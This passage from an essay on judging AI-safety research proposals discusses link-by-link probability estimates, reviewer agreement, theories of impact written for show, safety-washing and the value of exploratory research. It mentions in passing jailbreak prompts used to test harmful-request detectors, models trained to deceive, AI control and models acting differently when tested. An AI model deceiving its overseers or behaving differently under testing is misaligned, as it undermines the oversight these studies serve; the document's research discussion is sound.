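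### Long chains do often fail

The programmer Jeff Kaufman had estimated the chance that cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope that future technology can revive them, would work by multiplying a long list of probabilities. Yudkowsky called the estimate an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the multiple stage fallacy. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* that he had wanted cryonics to work. He had decided in advance how high the probability would have to be for him to sign up, and would have signed up if his estimate had reached it. He thought people have little to go on when they estimate something large and uncertain, and that working through the steps protects them from the planning fallacy, which is expecting one's plans to go more smoothly than they do.

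Several readers of Yudkowsky took Kaufman's side. One complained that the name makes it unclear whether the fallacy is using stages at all or only using them badly. Another recalled that the best forecasters at the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, used stages all the time.

Kaufman's point about planning is the more relevant one for research proposals, because researchers want their plans to work. Carol Weiss's job-training programme had fifteen small steps. If 90% of the young people who reached each step had got through it, only 21% would have got through all fifteen.

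Refusing to multiply probabilities doesn't remove the problem either. A researcher who gives a four-link route "about a 20% chance, overall" implies that the links' probabilities average roughly 0.67. An evaluator can ask whether the researcher believes that of each link.

The preference for moderate numbers can also make a total too high. *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* discusses the reverse of Yudkowsky's fallacy, in which somebody lists many ways an event could happen instead of many obstacles to it. Nanda's longlist has twenty entries. If each gets a cautious-seeming 5% chance and the entries are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64%. At 1% each, it is 18%, and few people can tell 1% from 5% by intuition.

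### How well safety researchers agree about proposals

All these estimates are judgments, so it matters whether a different judge would have given similar ones. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience to judge 135 experiment proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 had written the proposals, starting from questions based on real ones. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

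To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues took two proposals, noted which one a researcher preferred, and checked whether the pair of researchers who had not talked to that researcher preferred the same one. Before the discussions, they agreed 53% of the time, when chance would give 50%. After the discussions, agreement was 49% across all judgements and 68% among those that researchers marked as strongly confident, which were fewer than one in five. Discussion therefore seems to have helped researchers recognise which of their opinions were sound, without making their opinions more alike in general.

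Baig and colleagues then built a test for AI models from the clearest cases. They kept only pairs in which a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other, and limited how often any proposal could appear. That left 92 pairs, and they estimate that human researchers agree on these 77% of the time. In 50 of the pairs, another researcher had also scored both proposals, and agreement was 83%.

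The 77% agreement is encouraging for proposals of very different quality. The selection removed close calls, so the figure is little guide to the choice a funder usually finds hardest, between the last proposal to get money and the first to miss out. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which were better, so the researchers could also have agreed on the wrong answer.

The recorded discussions show why researchers disagreed. The most common cause, at 23% of cases, was different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would carry over to new situations. In another 21%, researchers weighed importance, novelty and ease differently. Unclear writing, doubt about how far a proposal had to answer its starting question, and ignorance of earlier work together explained 20%. In 17%, one of the researchers had misread the proposal.

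Link estimates could help with disagreements about facts, since two people who differ over whether a technique will carry over are giving different probabilities to one link. They would not help two people who agree on every probability but care about different outcomes. More time might also help. A commenter on *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion.

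### AI models as judges

AI models, which funders might hope to use as extra reviewers, did poorly on the 92 pairs. The best, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the human researcher 60% of the time. Almost all the others were close to chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, even though both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. With so few pairs, each score could be off by about 10 percentage points.

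One reason is that models gave too much weight to whether a proposal answered the question it started from, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues compared only proposals written for different questions, Fable 5's score rose to 69%. Swapping the order of two proposals could also change a model's stated probability by up to 25 points.

Models do better when the goal is fixed and somebody can measure the result. *TasteVal* (2026) compared models with human experts at choosing experiments for a given research problem, and the best model beat the experts. A model may therefore help choose how to test the first link of a route even if it is bad at judging whether the route is worth pursuing.

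### What grant reviewers' scores show

Ordinary research funders have far more data. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, analysed 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders. They report reliability as an intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between applications. The rest comes from chance, such as which reviewers were assigned. Researchers commonly call 0.75 good, and the Norwegian funders averaged between 0.50 and 0.65.

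A single reviewer is much less reliable. Earlier studies cited by Hesselberg and colleagues found reliabilities of 0.17 to 0.37 for the National Science Foundation in the United States and 0.26 for the Austrian Science Fund. Averaging several reviewers' scores raises reliability. If one reviewer has reliability *r*, the standard formula gives the average of *k* reviewers a reliability of *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). At the Austrian figure, three reviewers reach 0.51, and a funder would need nine to reach 0.75. Across all the earlier figures, reaching 0.75 takes between 6 and 15 reviewers. Few funders of AI safety research could find nine qualified people to read each proposal, and the formula assumes that reviewers' errors are independent.

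Choosing different reviewers probably wouldn't help much. Hesselberg and colleagues traced only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement to reviewers who consistently differed from their colleagues. About a quarter came from applications that divided reviewers, and more than half remained unexplained. Reviewers picked for their knowledge of the subject disagreed slightly more than general panel members did. Hesselberg and colleagues expect clearer criteria and more structured forms to help, but only a little. One such form could ask for a separate estimate for each link. A funder could test it by giving it to half of its reviewers and asking the other half for a single score.

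Agreement also depends on how strong the applications are. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* found that pairs of reviewers agreed on which side of a hypothetical funding line an application fell for 81% to 82% of the weaker applications but only 33% to 35% of the best. Part of this gap arises because the fundable scores covered a much narrower range, so a small difference could put an application on the other side of the line. Even so, reviewers can weed out poor applications much more reliably than they can choose among good ones.

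Reviewers can agree closely. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found very high agreement among reviewers for a large European funding scheme, even before they met to discuss the proposals. The study suggests that this may be partly because the proposals were generally good.

It is harder to tell whether reviewers are right than whether they agree. The literature review that Hesselberg and colleagues cite concludes that peer review is "at best, a weak predictor of future research performance". Predicting whether research will lower catastrophic risk is presumably even harder, because the effect depends on what companies and governments do with the results.

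### Using the estimates

Link estimates are most useful before anyone multiplies them. Suppose one evaluator gives the four links of the hidden-goals route 0.4, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.5, and another gives them 0.8, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.5. Both get 2%, but they disagree by a factor of two about whether the method works and about whether it finds anything new. A funder who sees only the totals will miss these disagreements, which the evaluators could investigate by looking for evidence. Evaluators should therefore write down their estimates separately and compare them link by link before they discuss a total.

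The totals are good enough to reject some projects. If a route comes to one in 10,000 even on its author's optimistic numbers, a funder can usually reject the project, provided that it has no exploratory value and the money has better uses. But the totals are too imprecise to rank a 2% project below a 3% one, because an error of 0.1 in each link could move the 2% estimate anywhere from 0.5% to 5.4%.

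A funder can also use estimates to decide what to pay for first. Suppose the hidden-goals project costs $500,000, and the team could spend the first $50,000 testing whether the method works on the models that matter. The funder expects it to fail that test 60% of the time. By paying the other $450,000 only after a success, the funder would spend $230,000 on average instead of $500,000, and would keep the same 2% chance of preventing the catastrophe. The saving depends on the test being decisive. If the team can try the method only on today's models, a pass would make it more likely, but not certain, that the method works on the models that matter, and the funder would sometimes pay the full amount for a method that later fails.

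## How to recognise a theory of impact written for show

A theory of impact is for show if the team would do the same work whether or not the theory were true. The team need not be dishonest. Researchers often choose a project because it interests them, write a justification when a form requires one, and never look at it again. A reader with no technical training can often tell by checking for five signs and asking the team a plain question about each.

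### Signs in the text

The easiest sign to spot is wording that would fit any project. "Our work will deepen understanding of advanced AI, inform policymakers and support responsible development" could describe work on a lie detector, an opinion poll or a history of computing. (The Shallow Review's website did this by accident when it gave two techniques the same theory of change.) A reader can test for this by asking which part of the text would be wrong if the team were working on something else. The lie-detector team could answer that its route to impact requires a company to let outsiders read its model's internals, which an opinion poll doesn't.

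Forms can encourage stock text. When NeurIPS required broader impact statements in 2020, its template suggested four points to cover. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) reports that some researchers simply worked through them.

The next sign is that the statement names nobody who would use the result. Writers find it easier to name the people their work might affect. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) analysed 300 of the NeurIPS statements and found that 64.3% named such people, while 7.3% recommended some action without saying who should take it. A paper on medical scans can name patients as the people affected, but patients don't choose a hospital's software. A reviewer can ask who the team has talked to and what those people said they would do with the result. Early in a project, "nobody yet" is an acceptable answer if the team knows whom it will approach.

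A statement may also describe every possible result as a success. Suppose a team proposes a test of whether models deceive their users. It says that a failure would expose a danger, a pass would show that current safety methods work, and mixed results would show that the field needs more research. A reviewer can ask what result would make the team stop. The team could fairly reply that the test is worth running whatever happens, as long as a company would release a model that passed and hold back one that failed. But some finding should still count against the test itself, such as a perfect score for a model that the team had trained to deceive.

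The fourth sign is a list of benefits with no harms. Ashurst and colleagues counted words in all 1,898 NeurIPS impact statements from 2020. Synonyms of "positive" appeared 4.6 times per statement on average and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times, although the conference had asked for both positive and negative impacts. Synonyms of "strength" appeared about twice as often as synonyms of "limitation". They call the count a crude proxy, since a writer can describe a benefit without using any such word. They also suspect that some researchers confused the statement with those in grant applications, which usually ask only for benefits.

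The question to ask is "How could this make things worse if it worked exactly as you hope?" Specifying that the method works matters because researchers are more willing to discuss what happens if it fails, and the obvious remedy for failure is more of their research.

### A theory that changed a decision

The fifth sign is that the theory never changed what the team did. A reviewer can ask what the team dropped or did differently because of it. A statement written after the experiments can't have changed them, and Nanayakkara and colleagues thought researchers had probably written many of the NeurIPS statements late in their projects. A team that is just starting can instead name an alternative it rejected and say why.

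Google DeepMind's interpretability team has a good way to recognise a theory of impact written for show. The team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into parts people can try to label. It had invested a lot in the method without knowing how well it worked, because nobody has a list of the true parts to compare the output with. The researchers reasoned that if the method would one day help with something as hard as detecting deception, it should already let them do something new.

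For a 2025 report, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues chose the task of detecting users' harmful requests from a model's internal activity. Some of the harmful requests came with a jailbreak, a trick that gets a model to ignore its rules. Some harmless requests looked alarming, such as one to count the words in a dangerous question. The team trained its detectors on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts of less familiar kinds, with jailbreaks the detectors had not seen.

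The rival method, a linear probe, learns from labelled examples which overall pattern of activity goes with harmful requests, without splitting that activity into meaningful parts. The team expected sparse autoencoders to do better on the unfamiliar prompts, because a detector built from a few meaningful parts should be less likely to rely on accidental features of its training examples.

The opposite happened. Given one harmful and one harmless prompt of an unfamiliar kind, the linear probe would score the harmful one higher about 99.9% of the time. A detector that used a single feature from a sparse autoencoder couldn't fit the training examples. With about twenty features, it fit them and worked on similar prompts, but did clearly worse than the probe on unfamiliar ones. The team suspected that its sparse autoencoders had seen too few real conversations, but training them further on chat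 data closed only about half the gap with the probe.

Smith and colleagues found this disheartening, but it was not enough by itself to make them change course. Other studies were also finding that simpler methods did as well or better, including *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025). Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both projects, so the two are not fully independent. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* also expresses doubt that reducing sparse autoencoders' error, the measure of progress described earlier, makes them more useful.

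After cutting back its work on sparse autoencoders, the team planned to compare models and to study both models deliberately trained to deceive and models that reason in writing before they answer. It said it might return to sparse autoencoders if it saw an important problem it could make progress on, or if somebody fixed the method's main faults.

The team also kept sparse autoencoders for some purposes. In an early version of the experiment, one of the sparse autoencoder features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The researchers then found that only the harmless set contained questions, while all the harmful prompts were instructions, so a detector could have scored well by looking for question marks. They corrected the data, which also helped the linear probe, so the final comparison understates what the sparse autoencoders contributed.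 However, Kantamneni and colleagues were able to find similar flaws with simpler tools. The team's later account, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, still recommends sparse autoencoders for discovering things that nobody thought to look for.

This is a strong case because an outsider can check it. The team made a prediction, published a result that contradicted it, and moved its own researchers to other work. But the decision came late. The team admits to "significant tactical errors" and says it learned little in the first six months about whether the method would achieve its purpose. The test was also less decisive than it had seemed. Smith and colleagues say they are now unsure whether even a perfect sparse autoencoder should beat a linear probe at this task. The team also had less to lose than many researchers would, since a small group whose grant is for sparse autoencoders might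 have to return the money or lay people off if it changed course.

### When everyone has to write one

Two large institutions have required researchers to write about the impact of their work and then dropped the requirement. Neither asked specifically about catastrophic risk, but both cases show how researchers respond to a compulsory statement.

At NeurIPS in 2020, the average broader impact statement was 169 words long. Roughly 10% of papers effectively opted out, some by writing only "Not applicable". In a survey that Ashurst and colleagues cite, the vast majority of researchers had spent less than two hours on their statement, and just under half had spent less than one. Reviewers could flag a paper that raised ethical concerns, but statements didn't have to meet any quality standard, so researchers had little reason to spend longer on them.

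The exercise did have benefits. Even in theoretical subjects, where the conference allowed researchers to opt out, 75% of papers included some discussion. In the same survey, 16% of researchers had sought outside help with their statement, and some supporters of the requirement said the thinking was the most valuable part. Ashurst and colleagues argue that one year with little guidance was too short a trial to show what such statements could achieve.

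In 2021, NeurIPS made the separate statement optional and introduced a checklist on which researchers said whether they had discussed any potential negative impacts on society. Eliassi-Rad and co-authors (2022) note that the conference could now also reject papers on ethical grounds. The risk of rejection gave researchers more reason to take the subject seriously, but any discussion now counted towards the page limit and left less room for their results.

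A checklist can be as empty as a paragraph. The best evidence comes from EMNLP, a large conference on language technology, which uses a checklist partly based on the NeurIPS one and published the answers for its accepted papers in 2025. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, analysed 73,922 of these answers. In the main part of the conference, 53% of researchers had not discussed the potential risks of their work. Researchers who answer "no" are often supposed to explain why, but 44.9% of 2,074 such explanations were blank or no longer than ten words. About 6% of the checklists contained contradictory answers.

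Some researchers who answered "yes" when asked if they had discussed risks pointed to a limitations section that covered only technical shortcomings. They may have had a reason to say yes, since an earlier study of a similar checklist found that papers with more "yes" answers were accepted more often. That may also be because careful researchers write better papers.

Length is only a rough measure of effort, because "we collected no personal data" is a complete explanation in five words. Jinnath and Zhao nevertheless recommend a minimum word count. That would probably produce longer explanations, but a researcher can easily write thirty words without explaining anything.

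Britain's national research councils required every grant application to include a section, called Pathways to Impact, on how the research would benefit people outside universities. Chubb and Watermeyer, in *Artifice or integrity in the marketization of research impact?*, examined how academics in Britain and Australia approached such statements. Applicants' words for them included "lies", "stories", "game-playing" and "bull-dust", according to Social Science Space's *Think of Impact Statements As Maps, Not Short Stories* (2020). The article's explanation is that researchers usually can't predict what will happen after a project ends. When a form requires a prediction anyway, some applicants will invent one.

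Chubb (2021), in *Epistemic corruption and the research impact agenda*, used interviews from 2012 to 2014 to argue that the wider system for rewarding impact had encouraged "epistemic vices", habits of mind that get in the way of honest inquiry. Such interviews can show that applicants felt pushed to exaggerate, but not how many of their statements were false or whether reviewers believed them.

In January 2020, the government confirmed that it would remove the impact sections. Many academics were delighted, according to Research Professional News' *What are the implications of UKRI’s altered impact strategy?*, which expressed hope for a "less tokenistic" replacement. Watermeyer still wanted universities to care about impact. In *Impact ‘agenda’ or impact ‘phantom’?* (2020), he called the change an opportunity to find a more meaningful arrangement between researchers and the public.

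The two requirements seem to have failed in different ways. NeurIPS didn't reward good statements, and many were hasty. The British councils asked applicants who needed money to describe the benefits of their research, and the applicants exaggerated. A funder who asks for a theory of impact is in the councils' position, so it should worry more about statements that sound too good than about short ones.

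### Work relabelled as safety

A statement can pass most of these checks even though the work mainly makes AI more capable. Ren and colleagues looked for this in their study of safety-washing. They scored 26 chat models for general ability, using twelve ordinary tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, then measured how closely each safety test's ranking of the models matched the ranking by general ability. Scores on around half of the safety tests closely tracked general ability or the amount of computing used to train the model.

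| What the safety test measures | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|
| Answering questions about long texts (used in research on supervising very capable AI) | 88.8% |
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% |
| Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

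For comparison, the correlation between the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American university entrance exams, is 81.5%. The first three tests therefore measure something very close to general ability. On the last three, more capable models tended to be less safe, so a company could not improve its score just by training a bigger model.

A test's name is a poor guide to which kind it is. For example, the Brier score is a common measure of calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. The score had a 95.5% correlation with the models' accuracy, because it also improves when they get more answers right. Another measure, which measures only the mismatch between confidence and accuracy, had a correlation of 20.1%. A company could train a more accurate model, report a better Brier score and truthfully say that it had improved on a standard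 measure of calibration.

An outsider can ask whether a bigger model would have done just as well without the team's method. The most convincing answer is a comparison in which the team applied its method to one model and left an identical copy unchanged. The Brier score may be suitable for that comparison, since both copies start with the same ability. Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will keep to such comparisons once a test becomes popular, and prefer tests on which making a model bigger doesn't improve its score.

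A problem can be important even if scores on a test for it correlate highly with general ability. False medical advice, for example, is dangerous even if next year's models will give less of it. But such a problem may shrink without help from safety researchers, which weakens the case for paying them to work on it. A test can also have a low correlation with general ability and still measure nothing useful.

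Capability research can get a safety label because the label helps attract publicity or grants. Ren and colleagues add that it can also happen because people assume that anything from a well-known safety team must be safety research. A reader can guard against this assumption by covering the names on a proposal and asking whether it would still look like safety work.

They also distrust long verbal arguments about what will make AI safe, because such arguments were bad at predicting which tests would track general ability. That is a fair warning to anyone who judges a theory of impact by how well it reads. But their calculation can show only whether a test measures something other than general ability, not whether anybody will use the result.

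### When a good statement costs nothing

A language model can now write a plausible theory of impact in seconds. Safety researchers disagreed a good deal, for example, about the model-written proposals in Baig, Joren and Benton's study. A model can also remove most of the signs above, because it will supply a specific failure, a named type of user, a stopping rule and two possible harms if an applicant asks for them.

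Language models make a convincing impact statement much weaker evidence that a proposal is sound. Suppose 30 of 100 proposals are sound, and that 80% of the sound teams but only 20% of the others can write a convincing statement. Then 38 proposals have one, and 24 of those, or 63%, are sound. If every team can get a convincing statement from a language model, all 100 proposals have one, only 30% of them are sound, and a funder who relies on the statements does no better than one who chooses at random.

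To check whether a theory of impact contains anything that required the applicant's own knowledge, a reader can give a language model the project's title and a one-line summary, ask it for a theory of impact, and compare the two. Whatever appears in both is probably no evidence of the team's own thinking. This check is more useful than trying to detect AI writing, which would flag applicants who have nothing to hide. Many good researchers write badly or are working in a second language, and a model can help them explain a route to impact they have thought about for months.

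The remaining evidence will mostly be facts that someone outside the team can confirm. A language model can invent a head of testing who wants the tool, or a failed approach that the team abandoned last year, but it can't produce the person or the original results. Talking to the team also helps, because people who have used a theory to make decisions can usually explain what would happen if one link failed, while people who first read it on the day they submitted it will have trouble.

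### Good statements, bad work and the reverse

Even a sincere and thorough statement is weak evidence about the work it accompanies. The longest impact statement at NeurIPS in 2020, at 4,337 words, was in the paper that introduced GPT-3, a forerunner of today's chatbots. It discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail, and some of the researchers contributed to the paper mainly by analysing such issues. Ashurst and colleagues treat the statement as an example of what the requirement could achieve. But GPT-3 helped to show how much more capable models become when developers make them bigger, and a reader can't tell from the statement whether the work made a catastrophe more or less likely.

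Short or careless statements can accompany good work. The theorists who opted out at NeurIPS did so within the rules. Statements averaged 182 words in papers whose researchers were all at American institutions, compared with 135 in papers from Chinese ones. Ashurst and colleagues suggest that this may reflect different attitudes to ethics, but also that some people find it harder to write in English. A reader who takes length as a sign of sincerity could mark researchers down because English isn't their first language.

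A funder who pays for empty work will eventually see that nothing came of the project, but one who turns down good work because of a careless paragraph may never discover the mistake. In the example with 100 proposals, a funder who rejected every unconvincing statement would lose six of the thirty sound projects before language models made any difference.

If part of a theory of impact seems written for show, that is a reason to ask the researcher about it, and only a bad answer is a reason to reject the project. Suppose a proposal says only that a tool "will improve oversight", and the funder asks who would use it. The researcher replies that an engineer at an AI company has been running an early version since March. According to the researcher, the engineer found that it missed lies in long conversations and asked for a fix, so the team put off its next paper. The researcher has named a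 user, a failure and a decision that changed as a result, and the funder can call the engineer to check.

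## Whether the requirement penalises exploratory research

A funder who insists on a theory of impact may reject research that has no foreseeable use but later proves important. Richard Ngo, a safety researcher who has worked at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, has made this objection twice. In 2023, in reply to Segerie, he asked readers to imagine someone describing the uses of electricity before anyone knew what it was, or Galileo defending astronomy on practical grounds. In December 2025 he commented on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the post in which Nanda's team announced its move away from reverse-engineering. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin predicting how their theories would change the world before they had thought of them, while considering only plans that would work within ten years.

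Ngo claims that the most important breakthroughs have uses nobody could have named in advance, and that people who ask for a causal route to impact will therefore reject the research that leads to them. Ngo also claims that the habit of asking makes researchers aim low, because they choose problems that are easy to justify. These three claims need separate tests, since the uses of breakthroughs could be unforeseeable even if the requirement does little harm.

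### Breakthroughs with no foreseeable use

Ngo's claim about Newton and Darwin, which he calls provocative, may well be true, but he chose those examples knowing how they turned out. Newton also spent decades on alchemy and biblical prophecy, and nobody cites those studies as a reason to fund open-ended research. Famous successes show that curiosity sometimes leads to major discoveries, but we can't use them to estimate how often it does.

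Suppose nine of the last ten breakthroughs in a field came from curiosity-led projects. If researchers carried out 9,000 such projects and only 1,000 with a stated use, both kinds produced one breakthrough per 1,000 projects, and this record would give a funder no reason to prefer curiosity-led work.

The story of Galileo also supports idle curiosity less than it seems to. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) tells it in reply to Nanda's team. By 1600 the glassmakers of Murano, near Venice, were grinding lenses for spectacles. In 1608 a Dutch spectacle-maker applied for a patent on a spyglass, which sold well at once. A year later Galileo built one that magnified twentyfold. He used it to show Venice's senators ships fifty miles away, and they doubled his salary. He then pointed it at the sky, where in Bau's telling there was no practical reason to look, and saw moons circling Jupiter.

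A reader objected that Galileo had long worked on the deepest scientific questions of his time, and looked up hoping to help answer them. Bau agreed, and added more to the post about Copernicus's theory that the Earth goes round the Sun. So although Galileo could not have named a practical use, he could have stated the question and what sort of observation would bear on it. The experiment was also cheap, since he already had the telescope. A practical use followed within a few years, when he offered the Spanish crown a way to find longitude at sea from the positions of Jupiter's moons.

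Potts makes a more recent version of the argument from his own career. He has watched several marginal topics in AI become mainstream, including reinforcement learning, which in his account went from "deeply unfashionable to the hottest thing" in 2022. He is therefore reluctant to dismiss whole areas, and worries about the damage he could do by steering people away from one that turns out to matter. His example is closer to the case of AI safety than Newton is. But people remember the unfashionable topics that became important better than the ones that stayed unfashionable for good reason.

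### What a required route would exclude

Even if nobody can name the uses of a breakthrough, a theory-of-impact requirement excludes the work only if the funder insists on a named use. In 2023, Ngo favoured interpretability because he considered it the best bet for a principled understanding of how deep learning works. He also thought people could make AI safe by design only if they understood what was going on inside it. This theory of impact has two links and mentions no product, user or date. Ngo thought the first link, from interpretability to understanding, was enough to recommend the work.

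He objects to the demand for more detail than anyone can honestly give. A funder who asked Galileo who would use his work, and for what, would have turned him down, though he could have given a good answer if asked what he might learn and what it would change. Many evaluators ask the first kind of question, and one who multiplies only the named links will still give an exploratory project zero. Researchers who are willing to invent a use will get through, as applicants to the British research councils did, so a strict version of the requirement would mostly exclude honest people.

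Ngo thought alignment researchers did too much backchaining and too little forward-chaining, and that more forward-chaining might lead them to something they could get useful feedback on. He was not against planning itself, and thought most machine-learning researchers made the opposite mistake.

Others answered in 2023 that money for safety research is limited, so even useful work has to be better than whatever else could be done in the same hour. That is true, but it doesn't settle much here, because nobody has a good estimate of how much an hour of exploratory research achieves. A funder who treats the missing estimate as a low one is assuming that exploratory research is worth less than the alternatives.

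### Whether researchers aim low

Ngo's list of unambitious work covers a good deal of AI safety, including tests of dangerous abilities, forecasts, alarming demonstrations, safety cases and a proposed Californian law. He complained that most of the field seemed to be working towards the goal of "write a really persuasive memo to send to politicians". He thought pragmatic interpretability was more principled than the rest of the list, but still a step in the same direction.

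At first he called all this work "marginalist", but in the discussion that followed he regretted the word because it mixed two complaints. One was about work whose main effect is political. The other was about engineering, by which he meant making models safer without discovering anything fundamental. He wanted more research that could reveal something basic about intelligence and, if it succeeded, let people know in advance that a system was safe. He said a project to stop models acting differently when tested could be useful engineering, but could also drift into gathering evidence to persuade politicians and the heads of AI companies.

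Some of the people Ngo had in mind did not think his description fit them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster on the list, pointed out that his group was writing plans meant to solve nearly all the problems at once. Ngo replied that he set a high bar for political ambition, which to him meant changing the system itself and not just getting it to do something. By that standard, most people in most fields have modest ambitions, whether or not they have a theory of impact.

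It's also unclear whether theories of impact are to blame. Nanda's team tried the ambitious project first and lowered its aims after disappointing results. Ngo guesses that the growing influence of effective altruism steered his generation away from attempting scientific breakthroughs, though he expects the full explanation to be more complicated.

The team's current rules are better evidence for his claim. Nanda's team wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and particularly values work that will be useful in the next two to five. A researcher who follows that rule will drop a problem that would take twenty years, however good the idea is. The team prefers shorter timescales because it might not have twenty years, and because even long-term progress usually consists of shorter steps that researchers can check.

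Aiming low could also reduce incremental progress. One participant in the discussion said that such progress often doesn't feel incremental to the people making it, and that looking for a principled method can be more productive than looking for the easiest way to get most of the benefit. The same person thought safety researchers had historically favoured principled methods too much, and might now be favouring them too little.

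### The case for incremental progress

Shah argued that small improvements might be enough to prevent a catastrophe. He said "the vast, vast majority of progress in the world" comes from such improvements, so anyone who thinks they could be enough should generally favour them. He listed several methods that might be enough, including AI control, which limits the damage an untrustworthy model can do, and monitoring a model's written reasoning. Researchers might not be able to tell beforehand whether these methods would be enough.

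Ngo sees that last point as the problem. He accepts that engineering might reduce the risk, but calls this "getting lucky" and would prefer not to rely on it. He said the only parts of AI safety that seemed robustly good to him were mechanistic interpretability and agent foundations, which is the theoretical study of what it means for a system to have goals and pursue them. He could not tell whether most of the rest was helping, doing harm or making no difference.

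Shah found this hard to reconcile with Ngo's belief that a catastrophe is less likely than not. He pictures the chance of success rising along an S-shaped curve as conditions improve, slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again. On a logistic curve, the standard curve of this shape, an improvement that raises a 50% chance of success to 62% would raise a 2% chance only to about 3%. Someone who thinks the situation is nearly hopeless can therefore dismiss small improvements and hope for a breakthrough, but someone who thinks the odds are closer to even should expect many ordinary projects to help.

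Shah mentioned two ways to hold both of Ngo's views. One is to believe that the world is almost certainly safe or almost certainly doomed whatever people do, and the other is to believe that people can't tell improvements from mistakes. He thought few people believed either, although Ngo's doubts about most safety work come close to the second. This disagreement affects how much a funder loses by requiring a causal route. A funder who thinks reviewers can recognise small improvements loses less, because the projects that have one are worth funding.

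Nanda's team concedes more to Ngo than Shah does, saying that basic science might have "heavier tails". In a heavy-tailed field, most projects achieve very little and a few account for most of the value. Suppose a focused project reliably produces 1 unit of benefit, while an exploratory one has a 1% chance of producing 200 units and otherwise produces nothing. The exploratory project is worth twice as much on average. But a funder who pays for ten exploratory projects has about a 90% chance of getting nothing, and one who pays for a hundred still has about a 37% chance. Small funders will find it hard to defend such a bet afterwards, even if it was a good decision.

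The team therefore thinks some researchers should follow their curiosity, though its members disagree about how many. Its advice is for the next person deciding what to work on. Because most researchers enjoy curiosity-led work, the team expects the field to have too much of it already, in which case that person should do something more practical. This would be a good answer to Ngo if the team could show that the field has too much. But it reports only an impression that most interpretability researchers favour basic science, and admits that it is hard to tell whether the ambitious kind is overcrowded. The advice would also stop being correct if enough researchers followed it, and nobody has said how they would notice.

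### Curiosity and more capable AI

Ngo's examples are all discoveries most people welcome. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptocurrency and AI safety, asked whether the same kind of curiosity had "got humanity into its current mess". He thought curiosity had been the main driver of AI progress until the past few years, when money and power took over. He hesitated to encourage more people to follow their curiosity, even within safety research, and said that some of his own interests, such as early cryptocurrency, might have done more harm than good.

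Dai was partly worried about what he calls illegible problems, which Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy* describes as crucially important issues that hardly anyone has noticed. If safety researchers solve only the problems everyone can see, a company may take this as permission to release a system whose other problems nobody has looked for. Good research could then make the situation worse, and Dai doubted that people led mainly by curiosity would be strategic enough to avoid this.

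Ngo replied that early AI researchers really were trying to understand thought, and that the rise of deep learning put this on hold while the field pursued scores that were easier to measure. On this account, too little curiosity was to blame. He acknowledged that such a story is easy to construct afterwards, and suggested testing it by checking whether many researchers had once avoided deep learning because it gave no insight into how thinking works. He suspected that they had, but had not looked it up.

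The history of interpretability research gives Dai some support, because several of its clearest unplanned benefits have been better models. Potts mentions a 2013 visualisation method that its inventors used to find a record-breaking image classifier, and a later discovery about how image models use their input that led to improved versions of those models. Anyone who wants more time to make AI safe would count these advances as setbacks, like the discovery of induction heads.

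Ngo's first claim therefore applies to harms as well as benefits. If nobody could have named the uses of electricity in advance, the same is true of its dangers. A funder who credits an exploratory project with unforeseen benefits should also allow for unforeseen harms, and the balance between them depends on the subject. Research into how a model represents honesty is probably less likely to backfire than research into why some models learn faster, even though a curious person might enjoy both equally.

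### Exploration with a loose purpose

Many researchers want something between a complete route to impact and none at all. Shah's bet on interpretability, for example, is on new affordances, meaning new things people can do with a model. He expected it to be very hard to predict what several more years of work would make possible, but he could give examples of what he hoped for.

One is a tool that finds the consideration that tips a model's decision. Suppose a model approves loans mainly because applicants own a house. A tester who knows this can write an application from someone who rents but is otherwise a safe borrower, and see whether the model wrongly rejects it. Shah thought the same tool could help after a warning shot, a harmful incident that falls short of a catastrophe. Investigators could use it to find out whether the model was deceiving people, exploiting a badly specified goal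 or missing some fact.

This standard can also exclude projects. Shah had become less excited about working out by hand how a model performs a small, well-defined task, because such projects kept using the same well-tested techniques. They taught researchers something about models but did not enable anyone to do anything new. Even if an exploratory proposal lacks a causal route to impact, a reviewer can apply this standard by asking what the team would be able to do afterwards that nobody can do now.

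Nanda prefers several loose theories to one fragile one, which leads to a similar test. His team advises curious researchers to start in a "robustly useful setting", one that looks promising for several reasons, not just because of one theory. The team's examples include models that reason before answering and real cases of deception, but not tiny models. Researchers can then explore freely for a limited time before looking for a task or prediction that would show whether they have found anything real.

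Two projects that the team supervised led to unexpected results. In one, Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando were using sparse autoencoders to study why models make things up, and found features that seemed to track whether the model knew any facts about a person or thing. By adjusting these features, they could make a model invent an answer instead of saying it didn't know, or claim not to know the answer to a simple question. They could not have promised this result in a proposal, because they were not looking for it.

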